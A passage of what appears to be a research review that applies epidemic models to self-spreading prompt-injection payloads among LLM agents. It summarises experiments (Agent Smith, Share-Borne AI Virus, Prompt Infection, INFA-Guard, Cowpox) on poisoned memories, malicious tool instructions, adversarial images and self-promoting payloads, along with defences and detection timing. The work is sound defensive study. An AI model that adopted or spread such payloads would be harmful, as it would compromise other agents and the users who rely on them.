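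With the early reproduction numbers of 1.3 to 2.1 from the 30-agent simulations, the final-size relation predicts outbreaks of 42–82%. The payload actually reached 60–100% of assistants. Two corrections close most of the gap:

| Model | Early R | Predicted size | With three seeds | With three seeds and corrected R | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 44% | 58% | 79% | 60–80% |
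| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 83% | 85% | 97% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 63% | 70% | 92% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 64% | 71% | 92% | 90–100% |

The first correction takes account of the three seeds, which made up a tenth of the population. The second is the rough correction from the previous section for agents that were already infected, which gives an R0 of about 1.8 for Luna, 2.6 for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 3.5 for Kimi-K2.6. (The Kimi-K2.6 prediction falls from 97% to 89% without the one agent that infected 19 others.)

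This agreement is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks. The second correction uses data from the same outbreaks the formula is supposed to predict, and several of the formula's other assumptions were false.

One of them is random contact. Suppose instead that every agent exchanges files with the same six partners, and an infected agent passes the payload along each link with probability 0.3. One partner is the agent that infected it, so it can infect five others and R is $5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$. Let $u$ be the probability that a given partner never passes the payload to a particular agent. Either the transmission fails, with probability 0.7, or it would have succeeded but the partner escaped infection from all five of its other partners. So

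$$u = 0.7 + 0.3u^5,$$

which gives $u = 0.796$. The agent escapes infection from all six partners with probability $u^6 = 0.25$, so a large outbreak reaches 75% of agents. With random contacts and the same R it would reach only 58%, because some agents would by chance receive few contacts or none. The difference shrinks as agents have more partners. *Pairwise approximation for SIR type network epidemics with non-Markovian recovery* (2016) derives a final-size relation for networks that turns into the classical one when the number of neighbours becomes infinite.

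The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had three to nine partners each, so fixed contacts may help explain why the uncorrected predictions were too low. However, an assistant's partners often also exchanged files with each other. This clustering was about twice as strong as in a random network of the same size, and it probably reduced the spread because more contacts were with assistants that were already infected.

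The assumption that infected agents eventually recover is also false. The researchers followed 1,473 infected assistants for up to 15 steps and found practically no loss of the goal or the spreading instruction from memory. Without recovery, an agent can keep infecting others for as long as the simulation lasts, so R0 has no fixed value. A payload with any chance of adoption should eventually infect every agent that keeps encountering it.

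The observed outbreak sizes depended on how long the users kept working. The researchers ended each run after 51–55 steps, once every assistant was infected or the payload could no longer reach the rest, but the users' schedule was limited to 60 steps. Across the 12 runs, 42 assistants escaped infection. Of these, 25 never read a file that the AI judge had found infected, although eight of the 25 read files the judge hadn't checked. More file sharing would probably have infected some of them.

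The other 17 read at least one infected file without taking up the goal. Fifteen of them ran Luna, including one that read six infected versions. This suggests that some Luna assistants were harder to infect, whereas the formula treats all agents as equally susceptible. If that resistance lasted, Luna's outbreaks would have stayed below 100% even with a much longer schedule.

### Spread after the attackers are gone

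A large outbreak may consist mostly of agents that the seeds infected directly. Removing the seeds tests whether the infection can sustain itself. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on groups of agents that answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. Attackers in the group used misleading arguments, poisoned memories or malicious tool instructions. A non-attacker counted as infected if it behaved correctly at first and later gave in to the attack.

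The researchers let the attackers act for one round. They then compared no defence, a defence against the attackers alone, and a defence against both attackers and infected agents. When they dealt only with the attackers, the attack success rate apparently still rose between the first and third rounds, by 5 percentage points for tool attacks and 7 for memory attacks. (The paper also gives increases of 30 and 11 points when infected agents remain. These equal the increases in its main results for GPT-4o-mini with no defence at all, so they may not measure the effect of leaving only the infected agents in place.)

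If success keeps rising without the attackers, new infections must outnumber recoveries, which would put the infected agents' effective reproduction number above 1. But some of the rise may come from agents that read an attacker's message in the first round and changed their behaviour later. The increases are also small, and the experiment lasted only three rounds.

The attack success rate is the share of agents that misbehave in a given round, so it is a prevalence. Without any defence it developed as follows:

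| Attack | Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading arguments (common-sense questions) | GPT-4o-mini | 36.0% | 50.2% | 59.3% |
| Misleading arguments (common-sense questions) | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 50.0% | 70.7% | 79.3% |
| Malicious tool instructions | GPT-4o-mini | 37.5% | 55.8% | 67.5% |
| Malicious tool instructions | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 17.7% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Poisoned memories | GPT-4o-mini | 27.3% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
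| Poisoned memories | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22.7% | 34.0% | 44.0% |

In five of the six cases, prevalence was still rising when the experiment ended, so the third-round figure is probably well below the eventual outbreak size. In the sixth, the tool attack on Qwen, prevalence fell slightly even though the attackers were still active.

The INFA-Guard defence replaces suspected attackers with copies of a benign agent and has a language model rewrite the replies of infected agents. In a group of 20 agents, it kept attack success at 9.0%, 9.7% and 9.1% over the three rounds, while success without a defence rose from 15.1% to 20.9%. The final outbreak size can't be determined from the defended figures, because the cumulative share would be about 10% if the same agents misbehaved in every round and nearly 28% if different agents did each time.

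### Cascades of false claims

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) reports a reproduction number and a cascade size for false claims passing between agents. Six agents, two each running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds and read their neighbours' previous answers between rounds. Jamshidi ran each configuration 100 times. In some configurations one or two compromised agents injected false claims, and in others the system that checked the claims was corrupt.

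The defence gave unreliable agents less influence, checked their claims against outside evidence and disabled the worst ones. Results for three network shapes were:

| Network | $R_0$, no defence | Cascade size, no defence | $R_0$, defended | Cascade size, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | 2.1 | 0.61 | 1.2 |
| Everyone connected | 1.13 | 4.8 | 0.81 | 2.5 |
| Scale-free (a few agents have most of the links) | 1.21 | 5.6 | 0.92 | 3.2 |

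The ranking seems plausible, but these numbers can't be used to test the final-size relation because Jamshidi never defines cascade size. It might count claims or repeated adoptions. It can't be the number of distinct infected agents, because it reaches 7.6 in a separate test of attack intensity, and the paper doesn't mention using more than the usual six agents in that test.

The reproduction number is also different from the one used so far. Jamshidi calculates an adoption probability for each link from the sender's confidence, the disagreement between the two agents and the structure of the network. R0 is the sum of these probabilities divided by the number of agents. This kind of average can be far too low when a few agents have most of the links, as in the earlier star network.

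The intensity test also casts doubt on the reported R0, which rises from 0.34 to 1.57 as the share of injected claims rises from 0% to 30%. Injecting more claims adds seeds, which should make an outbreak larger but not change how many others each infected agent infects. Agents might be more likely to adopt a claim after hearing it several times, but then the figure no longer describes the infections caused by a single infected agent in an otherwise susceptible population.

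Even a well-measured cascade of false claims would be an uncertain guide to compromise. A payload can instruct an agent to copy it and to use tools. A false claim contains no such instructions and spreads only if agents find it credible enough to repeat. An agent that believes the claim may still refuse a harmful request. The claim may also disappear when the agents move on to another question, whereas the payload in *Share-Borne AI Virus* remained in memory. INFA-Guard's tool attacks are closer to compromise, but its misleading-argument and memory attacks call for the same caution because success meant a wrong answer.

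Agents can also make false claims without contact with other agents. In Jamshidi's main comparison, 13.1% of a single agent's claims were false, compared with 11.8% for the undefended group. Talking to each other slightly reduced the overall error rate, even though the group's reported R0 was 1.08. Counting every agent with a false claim as infected would therefore show an outbreak even if nothing had spread.

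## Time to saturation

An outbreak that reaches 90% of agents in an hour can have the same final size as one that takes a month. The time to saturation tells them apart. If $y_t$ is the infected fraction in round $t$ and $L$ is the stated level, it is

$$T_L = \min\{t : y_t \ge L\}.$$

The infected fraction can be cumulative (agents infected at least once so far) or current (agents infected now). The cumulative fraction reaches a given level at least as early as the current fraction, which may never reach some levels. In the SIS model with an R0 of 4, for example, the current fraction settles at 75% and never reaches 90%.

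The doubling time differs from the time to saturation because it describes only the early phase, when nearly every contact reaches a susceptible agent. If the number of infected agents grows by half each round, it doubles every 1.7 rounds. At that rate, eight doublings, enough to turn one infected agent into 256, would take just under 14 rounds. But in a population of 256, infecting 90% takes about 17 rounds, because infected agents increasingly meet each other. The time to first detection is also a separate measure, since it depends on which agents the operators monitor and how well.

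### *Agent Smith*

The best-known saturation times come from the 2024 experiments of Gu and colleagues. Their agents ran mainly on LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023 that reads both images and text. In each round, the software randomly divided the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them. The questioner wrote a short plan, and its retrieval system picked the image in its album that best matched the plan. The questioner then sent that image to the answerer with a question. The answerer replied and added the image to its own album, which held ten images and discarded the oldest when full. The retrieval system nearly always picked the manipulated image when the album contained it, so an infected questioner usually passed it on.

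Infection went only from questioner to answerer. Each agent asks in half of the rounds on average, so an infected agent makes half a contact per round. With adoption probability $q$ and recovery probability $g$, the infected fraction follows the SIS equation

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,q\,y(1-y) - g\,y.$$

It grows from a small start only if $q > 2g$, which is the same as an R0 above 1, and then settles at $y^* = 1 - 2g/q$. Gu and colleagues propose this threshold as a test for defences, because any defence that brings $q$ down to $2g$ or less eventually clears the infection. Solving the equation gives the time to reach level $L$ from an initial fraction $y_0$:

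$$T_L = \frac{2}{q-2g}\,\ln\frac{L\,(y^*-y_0)}{y_0\,(y^*-L)}.$$

With one seed, $y_0$ is $1/N$, so the time to saturation grows with the logarithm of the population. If every transmission succeeds and nobody recovers, going from a million agents to a billion adds only $2\ln 1000 \approx 14$ rounds. An attacker who had to compromise agents at one per round would need 231 rounds to reach 90% of 256 agents, and a thousand times longer for a thousand times as many.

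The formula treats time as continuous, but the experiment ran in rounds. The corresponding update for each round is $y_{t+1} = y_t + \tfrac{1}{2}y_t(1-y_t)$. With one of 256 agents infected at the start, it gives 9% infected after 8 rounds, 49% after 13, 83% after 16 and just over 90% after 17.

| 256 agents, one seed | Rounds to 90% |
|---|---|
| Formula with $q=1$, $g=0$ | 15.5 |
| Round-by-round update with $q=1$, $g=0$ | 17 |
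| Measured, cumulative | 15–17 |
| Measured, current | 16–19 |

The formula gives a shorter time because, like the continuous version of the *AgentWorm* calculation, it lets new infections spread before the round ends. The early growth factor is therefore $e^{0.5} = 1.65$ per round instead of 1.5. The measured current figures lag behind the cumulative ones partly because an agent that carries the image produces nothing harmful in a round when it answers a clean agent.

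The measurements are too noisy to show which calculation is better. The seed has a one-in-eight chance of being an answerer in all of the first three rounds, which would delay the outbreak by three rounds. The experiments also seem to have reused the same random pairings. In the runs with short, similar conversations, all four versions of the image had infected exactly 59 of the 256 agents (23.05%) after eight rounds.

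The largest run is a better test because chance matters much less with over a million agents. After 22 rounds, 96.23% were currently infected. The round-by-round update predicts 96.25%, an error of only 0.02 percentage points, while the formula predicts 98.3%.

For that run, Gu and colleagues put the image into the albums of 1,024 agents at the start to save computation. The paper's opening figure instead describes an adversary who gives the image to one randomly chosen agent, after which nearly all of the million agents become infected within 27 to 31 rounds. From a single seed, the outbreak would have needed about 14 more rounds by the formula, or 17 more by the update.

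The large runs also can't confirm that time to saturation grows with the logarithm of $N$. Gu and colleagues used about 16,000, 131,000 and 1,049,000 agents but always started with one infected agent in 1,024, so the infected fraction after 22 rounds was nearly the same in all three runs, at 95–96%. A smaller comparison, which started with one infected agent among 256 or 1,024, showed the expected delay in the larger population.

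### Memory size and hidden carriers

A smaller album slowed the outbreak. With room for only two pictures, the current infection rate took 23 to 24 rounds to reach 90%, compared with about 17 to 18 for an album of ten. (Longer text histories made little difference.)

An agent with a two-picture album loses the manipulated image after receiving two clean pictures. Early in the outbreak that takes about four rounds, since agents receive a picture every other round on average. That corresponds to a $g$ of about 0.25 and an R0 of about 2, for which the SIS model predicts infection will level off at 50%. Infection passed 90% because most circulating pictures were eventually copies of the manipulated one, and agents that might have lost it kept receiving it. Estimating the recovery probability from the first few rounds would therefore have made the outbreak look much less serious than it was.

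Saturation can also be invisible if carriers don't show symptoms. Gu and colleagues calculate the current infected fraction as the fraction of carriers multiplied by $\alpha$, the probability that a carrier produces the harmful output. If $\alpha$ is 0.85, the infected fraction cannot exceed 85% on average, even when every agent carries the image. In one of their theoretical examples, with $q = 0.8$, $g = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, the infected fraction settles at 71%.

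When outbreaks with weaker images seemed to stall or collapse, $\alpha$ fell while the image kept spreading. These runs would have no saturation time if we counted harmful outputs, but might have a fairly short one if we counted albums containing the image.

### Runs that never reach the level

Suppose a researcher simulates ten outbreaks for 60 rounds each. Six reach 90% infected, in rounds 20, 22, 25, 30, 41 and 48. Two die out, and two are still growing when the simulation ends. The mean over the six successful runs is 31 rounds, but this ignores the other four. Entering 60 for those four gives a mean of 42.6, which is no better, because the 60 reflects only the length of the simulation.

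A better summary is the fraction of all runs that have reached the level by each round. Here it is 40% by round 30 and 60% by round 60. It could eventually rise to 80% if both unfinished runs reach the level, but no higher, because the other two runs died out. The median over all ten runs, 44.5 rounds, is also valid, because it requires knowing only that the other four had not reached the level by round 48.

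If runs stop at different times, the Kaplan–Meier estimator can make use of the incomplete ones. *Share-Borne AI Virus* applied it to the number of hops, but it works for rounds too. The estimated fraction of runs still below the level after round $t$ is

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right),$$

where $n_j$ is the number of runs still under observation and below the level just before round $j$, and $d_j$ is the number that reach it in that round. For example, suppose two of ten runs reach the level in round 20. Four of the others stop in round 30 because the computing budget runs out, and two of the remaining four reach the level in round 40. The estimate is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, so about 60% of runs would have reached the level by round 40. Simply dividing four successes by ten runs gives 40%.

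This assumes that the runs that stopped early would have behaved like those that continued. The assumption does not hold for extinct outbreaks, which cannot reach the level, so they should stay in $n_j$ until the end.

Two reruns of *Agent Smith*, both with 128 agents and 64 rounds, show how researchers handle missing times. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, tested a defence that needs only a few protected agents. When one of them detects the manipulated image, it circulates a harmless image that the retrieval system selects over the manipulated one. With four protected agents, the cumulative infection rate did not reach 95%, and the paper gives the time as "≥ 64". "Never" would be more accurate, because only 0–3% of agents were currently infected by round 50 and the outbreak was practically over, whereas "≥ 64" suggests that the rate might have reached 95% a little later.

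The 85% level is also misleading because it understates the benefit of the defence. The defence cured nearly all agents soon after the cumulative rate reached 85%, while without it almost all agents stayed infected. But the cumulative rate took 25 to 36 rounds to reach 85% with the defence and 18 to 24 without, which shows only a modest delay.

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, report a dash instead of a time when a run didn't reach a given infection level within 64 rounds. Their defence has each agent simulate its own future conversations and remove images that make those conversations suspiciously alike. It kept cumulative infection at or below 5.47%, or seven agents out of 128, so all its saturation times are dashes and the maximum infection rate is a more useful metric.

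Without a defence, Ma and colleagues' outbreaks reached 95% cumulative infection by about round 13, compared with rounds 20 to 35 in *Cowpox*. Both reruns used LLaVA-1.5 with the same memory sizes. Ma and colleagues started with four infected agents and *Cowpox* apparently with one, but that difference should account for only about three rounds. Saturation times can evidently differ a lot between studies that appear to use the same set-up.

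### *Prompt Infection* and newer models

Lee and Tiwari measured the time to full infection in their simulated town of GPT-4o agents. They give the times for 10 and 20 agents in turns but those for larger towns only as percentages, apparently of the number of agents. The number of infected agents can at most double in a turn if each agent has one partner, which sets a lower limit:

| Agents | Fewest possible turns | Reported turns to full infection |
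|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 30 | 5 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 6 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 6 | 10.7 |

Lee and Tiwari conclude that the infection spreads more efficiently in larger populations, because the number of turns to full infection falls from 47% of the number of agents to 21%. But this percentage always falls as the population grows if spread is exponential. Relative to the fastest possible outbreak, the infection spread more slowly in the larger towns, taking 1.8 times the minimum number of turns with 50 agents and 1.2 times with 10. Full infection is also a poor threshold because the time to reach it depends entirely on when the last agent happens to meet an infected one. A 90% threshold would be less sensitive to chance.

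These times apply only to the payload that raised its own importance score. GPT-4o rated that payload 10 out of 10, but gave the version without the manipulation an average of 1.94. The second version died out after three turns, so it never reached full infection.

Evidence on more recent models comes from different kinds of experiment. In the 30-agent simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the payload reached only 60–80% of GPT-5.6 Luna assistants, so time to 90% is undefined for those runs. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) studied false beliefs planted in group discussions and measured the agents' private answers. Five of its six models reached half of their final infection rate within one round, and about 80% of the eventual infections had occurred by round 4.

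The final infection rates ranged from 31% to 76%. A model that ends at 31% reaches half of that rate when 15.5% of agents are infected, and it never reaches 50% of all agents. Researchers should therefore say whether a level is a share of all agents or of those eventually infected.

The order in which the models reached a low infection rate also didn't predict their final rates. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest rate after the first round, at 23%, but the highest at the end. These agents were exposed to persuasive claims, not self-copying payloads, so the times shouldn't be compared directly with those from *Agent Smith*.

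### From rounds to hours

A round has no fixed length, so seventeen rounds take under three minutes if agents exchange messages every ten seconds, and more than two weeks if they do so once a day. The time a simulation takes to run doesn't indicate how long real rounds would take. Gu and colleagues needed eight A100 processors for nearly a month to simulate 32 rounds with a million agents, or almost a day per round, but real agents that run in parallel could complete a round much faster.

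The speed of spread depends on the timing of contacts as well as their number. Suppose each agent contacts four others a day, half of these contacts transmit the payload, no agent recovers, and susceptible agents remain plentiful. If all the contacts happen at once every night, each infected agent infects two others and the number of infected agents triples each day. If the contacts are spread over four separate rounds, agents infected in the morning can infect others in the afternoon, and the number grows by a factor of $1.5^4 \approx 5.1$ per day. A thousandfold increase takes 6.3 days in the first case and 4.3 in the second.

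Infections can grow linearly rather than exponentially. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, growth was roughly linear, with about one new infection every two steps. At that rate, going from 3 infected agents to 27 out of 30 would take 48 steps. The doubling time increases during such an outbreak, from 6 steps for the first doubling to 12 for the second and 24 for the third. An analyst who used the first doubling time to predict saturation would expect it much too soon.

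Population size affects the time to saturation much more when infections occur at a constant rate than when they grow exponentially. With exponential growth of 50% per round, ten times as many agents add fewer than six rounds. If infections stayed at one every two steps, reaching 90% of 300 agents would take 534 steps, but a larger population would probably exchange more files and so produce more infections per step.

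### How much time defenders have

The same R0 can leave defenders with hours or with days. Take the two outbreaks with an R0 of 4 compared earlier, in which agents recover with probability 0.25 or 0.01 per round, and give each a population of 1,000 agents and one seed. With an adoption probability of 0.5, agents make two contacts per round in the first population and one every 12.5 rounds in the second. The SIS model then gives these times:

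| | Frequent contact, fast recovery | Rare contact, slow recovery |
|---|---|---|
| $R_0$ | 4 | 4 |
| Growth per round at the start | 75% | 3% |
| First round with 50% infected | 13 | 247 |
| Time if a round lasts an hour | 13 hours | 10 days |
| Infected agents after 24 hours | about 750 | about 2 |

A security team that takes a day to respond would be too late in the first population but would have two agents to clean up in the second.

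The time to saturation overstates the time available, because nobody responds before noticing the outbreak. In the round-by-round calculation for 256 agents, 6% are infected after round 7. If the operators notice at that point, the infected fraction when they act depends on their delay:

| Delay after noticing | Infected when operators act |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3 rounds | 20% |
| 6 rounds | 49% |
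| 10 rounds | 90% |

Saturation takes 17 rounds, but operators who need ten rounds to respond would achieve little. Starting with more infected agents shortens the time to saturation further. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues increased the initial number from 1 to 16, the infection curves moved earlier but kept almost the same shape and peak.

Monitoring more agents leads to earlier detection. In the random chats of *Agent Smith*, each monitored agent has a probability of $y/2$ of receiving the image in a round when a fraction $y$ of agents is infected. While infections grow by half per round, these probabilities, summed over all rounds so far, come to about $3y/2$ per monitored agent. The expected number of exposures among monitored agents therefore reaches one when about 17% of the population is infected if four agents are monitored, and when about 4% is infected if 16 are.

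The *Cowpox* results fit this pattern. Nothing slows the image until a protected agent receives it. Increasing the number of protected agents to 16 made the infection peak earlier and at only about 40%, compared with as much as 100% otherwise. The peak was still well above 4% because the protective picture also took time to spread.

According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the agents operated inside Hugging Face's systems for days before anyone detected them. Most agents on the message board had joined the attack within hours, so a response that began only after detection came too late to stop them from joining, whether or not contagion was the cause.

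## Where the spread among agents departs from simple epidemic models

Most of the calculations so far assume that each contact acts independently, the payload stays the same, agents differ independently in how easily they become infected, and the outbreak doesn't change who contacts whom. All four assumptions can fail for AI agents. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on opinions, conventions or emotions, so it is more useful for understanding how agents can influence each other than how a compromise spreads.

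### Contacts that reinforce each other

If each contact with an infected agent independently transmits the infection with probability $q$, an agent with $m$ such contacts becomes infected with probability $1-(1-q)^m$. Researchers call this simple contagion. In complex contagion, several senders together persuade an agent that one alone would not.

Suppose each of 100 agents reads the output of five others, chosen at random, in every round. One infected sender persuades a reader with probability 2%, and two persuade it with probability 4%, as independence predicts. Three or more persuade it with probability 90%. Infected agents recover with probability 0.25 per round. A researcher who tests one sender at a time finds a $q$ of 0.02 and calculates an R0 of $5 \times 0.02/0.25 = 0.4$, so the payload should die out. The average numbers per round are:

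| Infected agents | New infections, independent contacts | New infections, with reinforcement | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 23 | 12.5 |

With five infected agents, the outbreak shrinks with or without reinforcement. With more than about 18, reinforcement makes the outbreak grow until it levels off at about 77 infected agents. An attacker who compromised 20 agents at once could cause a large outbreak, and operators would have to bring the number below about 18 before the infection died out by itself.

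Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured reinforcement in how LLM agents share social-media posts. They told agents running Mistral 7B how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, and asked whether they would share it too. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, the probability that an agent would share it was at most 1% for each of the four posts. If contacts acted independently, 20 sharing accounts would raise this probability to at most $1-0.99^{10} \approx 10\%$. When 20 of 100 accounts had shared it, the measured probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post.

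The proportion of sharing accounts is 20% in both cases, so the proportion alone doesn't determine the response either. Agents that followed 20 accounts became more likely than not to share once 28–34% of those accounts had shared. For agents that followed 152, the threshold was 8–12%. Baumann and Starnini's calculations closely matched simulations with 1,000 language-model agents when they used the response measured for each number of contacts. Using a response averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts gave the wrong tipping points.

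The post about gun rights needed little reinforcement. When one of three accounts had shared it, an agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. A model can therefore need several senders before it shares one message but only one sender for another, so researchers have to test for reinforcement separately for each payload.

Reinforcement also changes which networks are dangerous. Clustering probably slowed the payload in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, but it can help spread when agents need reinforcement. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) explains that a clustered group can supply several senders at once, while a link to a distant group usually supplies only one, which may be too few. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) found this effect with claims about the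 next day's temperature in Boston. In networks of 30 agents running a small Qwen model, the claims reached an average of 67% of agents when the network was clustered and 43% when it was close to random.

Their simulation expressed the proportion of believing neighbours as a number out of ten, so an agent with one believer among two neighbours received the same prompt as an agent with five among ten. Baumann and Starnini's results suggest that agents would respond differently in the two cases, so the size of the clustering effect is uncertain.

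It is also unclear whether reinforcement matters much for compromise. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, most infected assistants had read no known infected file before the one that apparently infected them. One contact can therefore be enough, but a second might still raise the risk more than it would if contacts acted independently. Researchers could test this by exposing fresh agents to the same payload from one, two or four senders. If one sender succeeds 30% of the time, independent contacts would infect 51% of agents with two senders and 76% with four.

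### Payloads that change from hop to hop

A formula with a single $q$ assumes that the tenth agent in a chain receives the same payload as the first. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, point out that agents often summarise, compress or paraphrase what they pass on. This can weaken a payload's claim to authority, remove steps from its instructions or delete the part that tells the next agent to spread it. The paper describes this loss in general terms and gives no rates per hop.

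*Share-Borne AI Virus* gives some idea of the size of the effect on compromise. In the version of its attack without an attacker's server, 68% of infected assistants' documents carried the payload at the first hop, and about 35% did at the second and third.

Measuring only the first hop overstates R whenever the payload loses some of its ability to spread along the way. Suppose a researcher finds that each seed infects 1.5 agents. If nothing else changes, later agents infect only $1.5 \times 35/68 = 0.77$ others each, and the outbreak reaches an average of $1 + 1.5/(1-0.77)$, or between seven and eight agents, including the seed. If R were 1.5 at every hop, a large outbreak in the SIR model would reach 58% of the population, whatever the population's size.

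Changes to a payload could also help it spread. If an agent happens to rewrite it in a form that other agents copy more readily, that form will gradually make up more of the outbreak, and R may rise. To detect either trend, researchers need to measure R separately for each hop and use a test for infection that recognises altered versions.

### Agents that share a model

A simple epidemic model can often treat differences in people's resistance to a disease as independent. This assumption can fail for agents, because a thousand of them may all run the same language model. A payload that works on one will then probably work on many of the others.

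The experiment by Niu and colleagues shows how an average adoption probability can hide fixed differences between agents. Each of the six agents had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, while the false report had a reliability of 0.80. The two agents whose sources were less reliable than the report adopted the false answer whenever they encountered it. The agent with an equally reliable source responded that it was unsure, and the other three always kept the correct answer.

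The average adoption rate was one third, but no agent had a one-in-three chance of adopting the answer. If each contact gave an agent an independent one-in-three chance of adopting it, 87% of agents would adopt it after five contacts. If each agent instead always accepted or always rejected the answer, the share would stay at one third regardless of the number of contacts. In the tasks that ran until the spread stopped, raising the number of neighbours from four to five didn't increase the final share of agents misled.

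In that experiment the agents' different sources caused the correlation between one contact and the next. A shared model can also correlate the responses of different agents. Suppose each of $N$ agents adopts a payload with probability $q$, and the correlation between any two agents' responses is $\rho$. The standard deviation of the fraction that adopts it is

$$\sqrt{q(1-q)\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right]}.$$

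If each of 100 agents has a probability $q = 0.3$ of being compromised by a payload, the standard deviation of the fraction compromised is 4.6 percentage points when their responses are independent and 33 points when the correlation between them is 0.5. With 10,000 agents, the first figure falls to about 0.5 points but the second is still 32. Testing more copies of the same model therefore does little to reduce the uncertainty about a new payload.

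The average can also hide large outbreaks that the results for individual payloads would reveal. Suppose three payloads in ten succeed in 90% of contacts with a given model and the other seven never succeed. The average $q$ is 0.27, so if an infected agent makes three contacts, the average R0 is 0.81. But the three successful payloads each have an R0 of 2.7, and a large outbreak of one of them would infect about 92% of agents in the SIR model.

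Shared weaknesses also make some repairs more effective. An update that makes a model refuse a payload protects every agent running that model at once, whereas random immunisation protects agents one by one.

### Contacts that change during an outbreak

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed networks with well-mixed populations, in which any agent can meet any other. The study concerns conventions, which are not a form of compromise. Pairs of agents repeatedly tried to choose the same word from two options. Instead of calling a language model for each choice, the researchers used response probabilities previously extracted from four models, which let them simulate up to 100,000 agents.

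For one word pair, agents based on Llama 3.1 reached agreement in every run when each had four fixed partners. They never did in a well-mixed population, or when the researchers reshuffled the partners before every interaction, although each agent still had four. Agreement therefore required lasting relationships.

Passaro and colleagues measured what share of agents had to insist on the other word to overturn an established convention. For GPT-4o and the convention its populations normally preferred, the median was 17% in a well-mixed population and 12% when each agent had four fixed partners. For Llama, the median was lower in the well-mixed population, at 24% compared with 31%. A well-mixed model can therefore make a population with fixed partners look either more or less robust than it is.

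Agents may choose whom to address, which a model with a fixed network leaves out even if its links are correct. In the AutoGen framework, for example, software selects the next speaker in a group chat based on the conversation so far, so a payload could influence who speaks next. At OpenAI, agents created new contacts by setting up the message board that others later used in the Hugging Face attack.

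Suppose clean agents each contact one other agent per round, but infected agents contact three because the payload contains instructions to spread it. With $q = 0.2$ and $g = 0.25$, using the contact rate of clean agents gives an R0 of $1 \times 0.2/0.25 = 0.8$, while using the rate of infected agents gives the correct value, $3 \times 0.2/0.25 = 2.4$. If other agents notice the unusual messages and stop reading them after two rounds, an infected agent can spread the payload for only 1.75 rounds on average, and R0 falls to $3 \times 0.2 \times 1.75 = 1.05$. Researchers should count contacts separately for clean and infected agents, and check whether those counts change as an infection continues.

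### Fitting the models to recorded spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted an epidemic model to groups of five agents that worked together for five rounds. They gave one agent a random codeword unrelated to the task and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact codeword, which measures copying rather than compromise. They ran 20 trials on each of four networks.

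Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ is infected in round $t$. With $q$ for the probability of spread along one link per round and $g$ for recovery, their model is

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-g)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_j\bigl(1-q\,s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where the product covers the agents whose output agent $i$ reads. The first term is the probability that the agent was already infected and hasn't recovered. The square bracket is the probability that at least one sender infects it, assuming that the senders act independently.

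| Network | Fitted $q$ | Fitted $g$ | Typical error | Infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 3 points | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 3 points | 92% |
| Chain with some two-way links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 7 points | 82% |
| Everyone connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 points | 98% |

The errors (square roots of the reported mean squared errors) are small, but the fit is a weak test because Xie and colleagues fitted two parameters for each network to an average curve with only four points after the first. They also gave every agent the same initial probability of infection, which ignores the seed's position in the network.

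The fitted $q$, which is supposed to describe how readily an agent takes up the codeword from one sender, was 0.92 in the chain but 0.37 in the fully connected group. Starting from one infected agent, the fully connected group would average 4.7 infected agents after one round if $q$ were 0.92, compared with 2.5 at 0.37. Agents that read four messages at once may attend less to each, but the experiment can't establish the reason. Either way, a $q$ measured in one network may predict spread poorly in another.

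The one-way chain also shows that a payload can travel through an entire small group without passing the threshold for sustained spread. Xie and colleagues predict early growth if $q$ times the network's largest eigenvalue exceeds $g$. That eigenvalue is zero in a one-way chain because no path leads back to an earlier agent, so the criterion predicts no growth, but the codeword still reached 92% of agents.

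The model fitted records of real attacks less closely, with an average mean squared error of 0.029, equivalent to a typical error of about 17 percentage points. In these attacks, Xie and colleagues injected false claims into the work of six agent frameworks. This is closer to compromise, although the claims did not have to be copied word for word. LangGraph and CrewAI both used a star network, but the fitted $q$ was 0.47 for LangGraph and 0.22 for CrewAI. The attack corrupted the final product in nearly all LangGraph runs and 42% of CrewAI runs. Network shape therefore explains only part of the result, and each framework's rules for passing on messages probably explain some of the rest.

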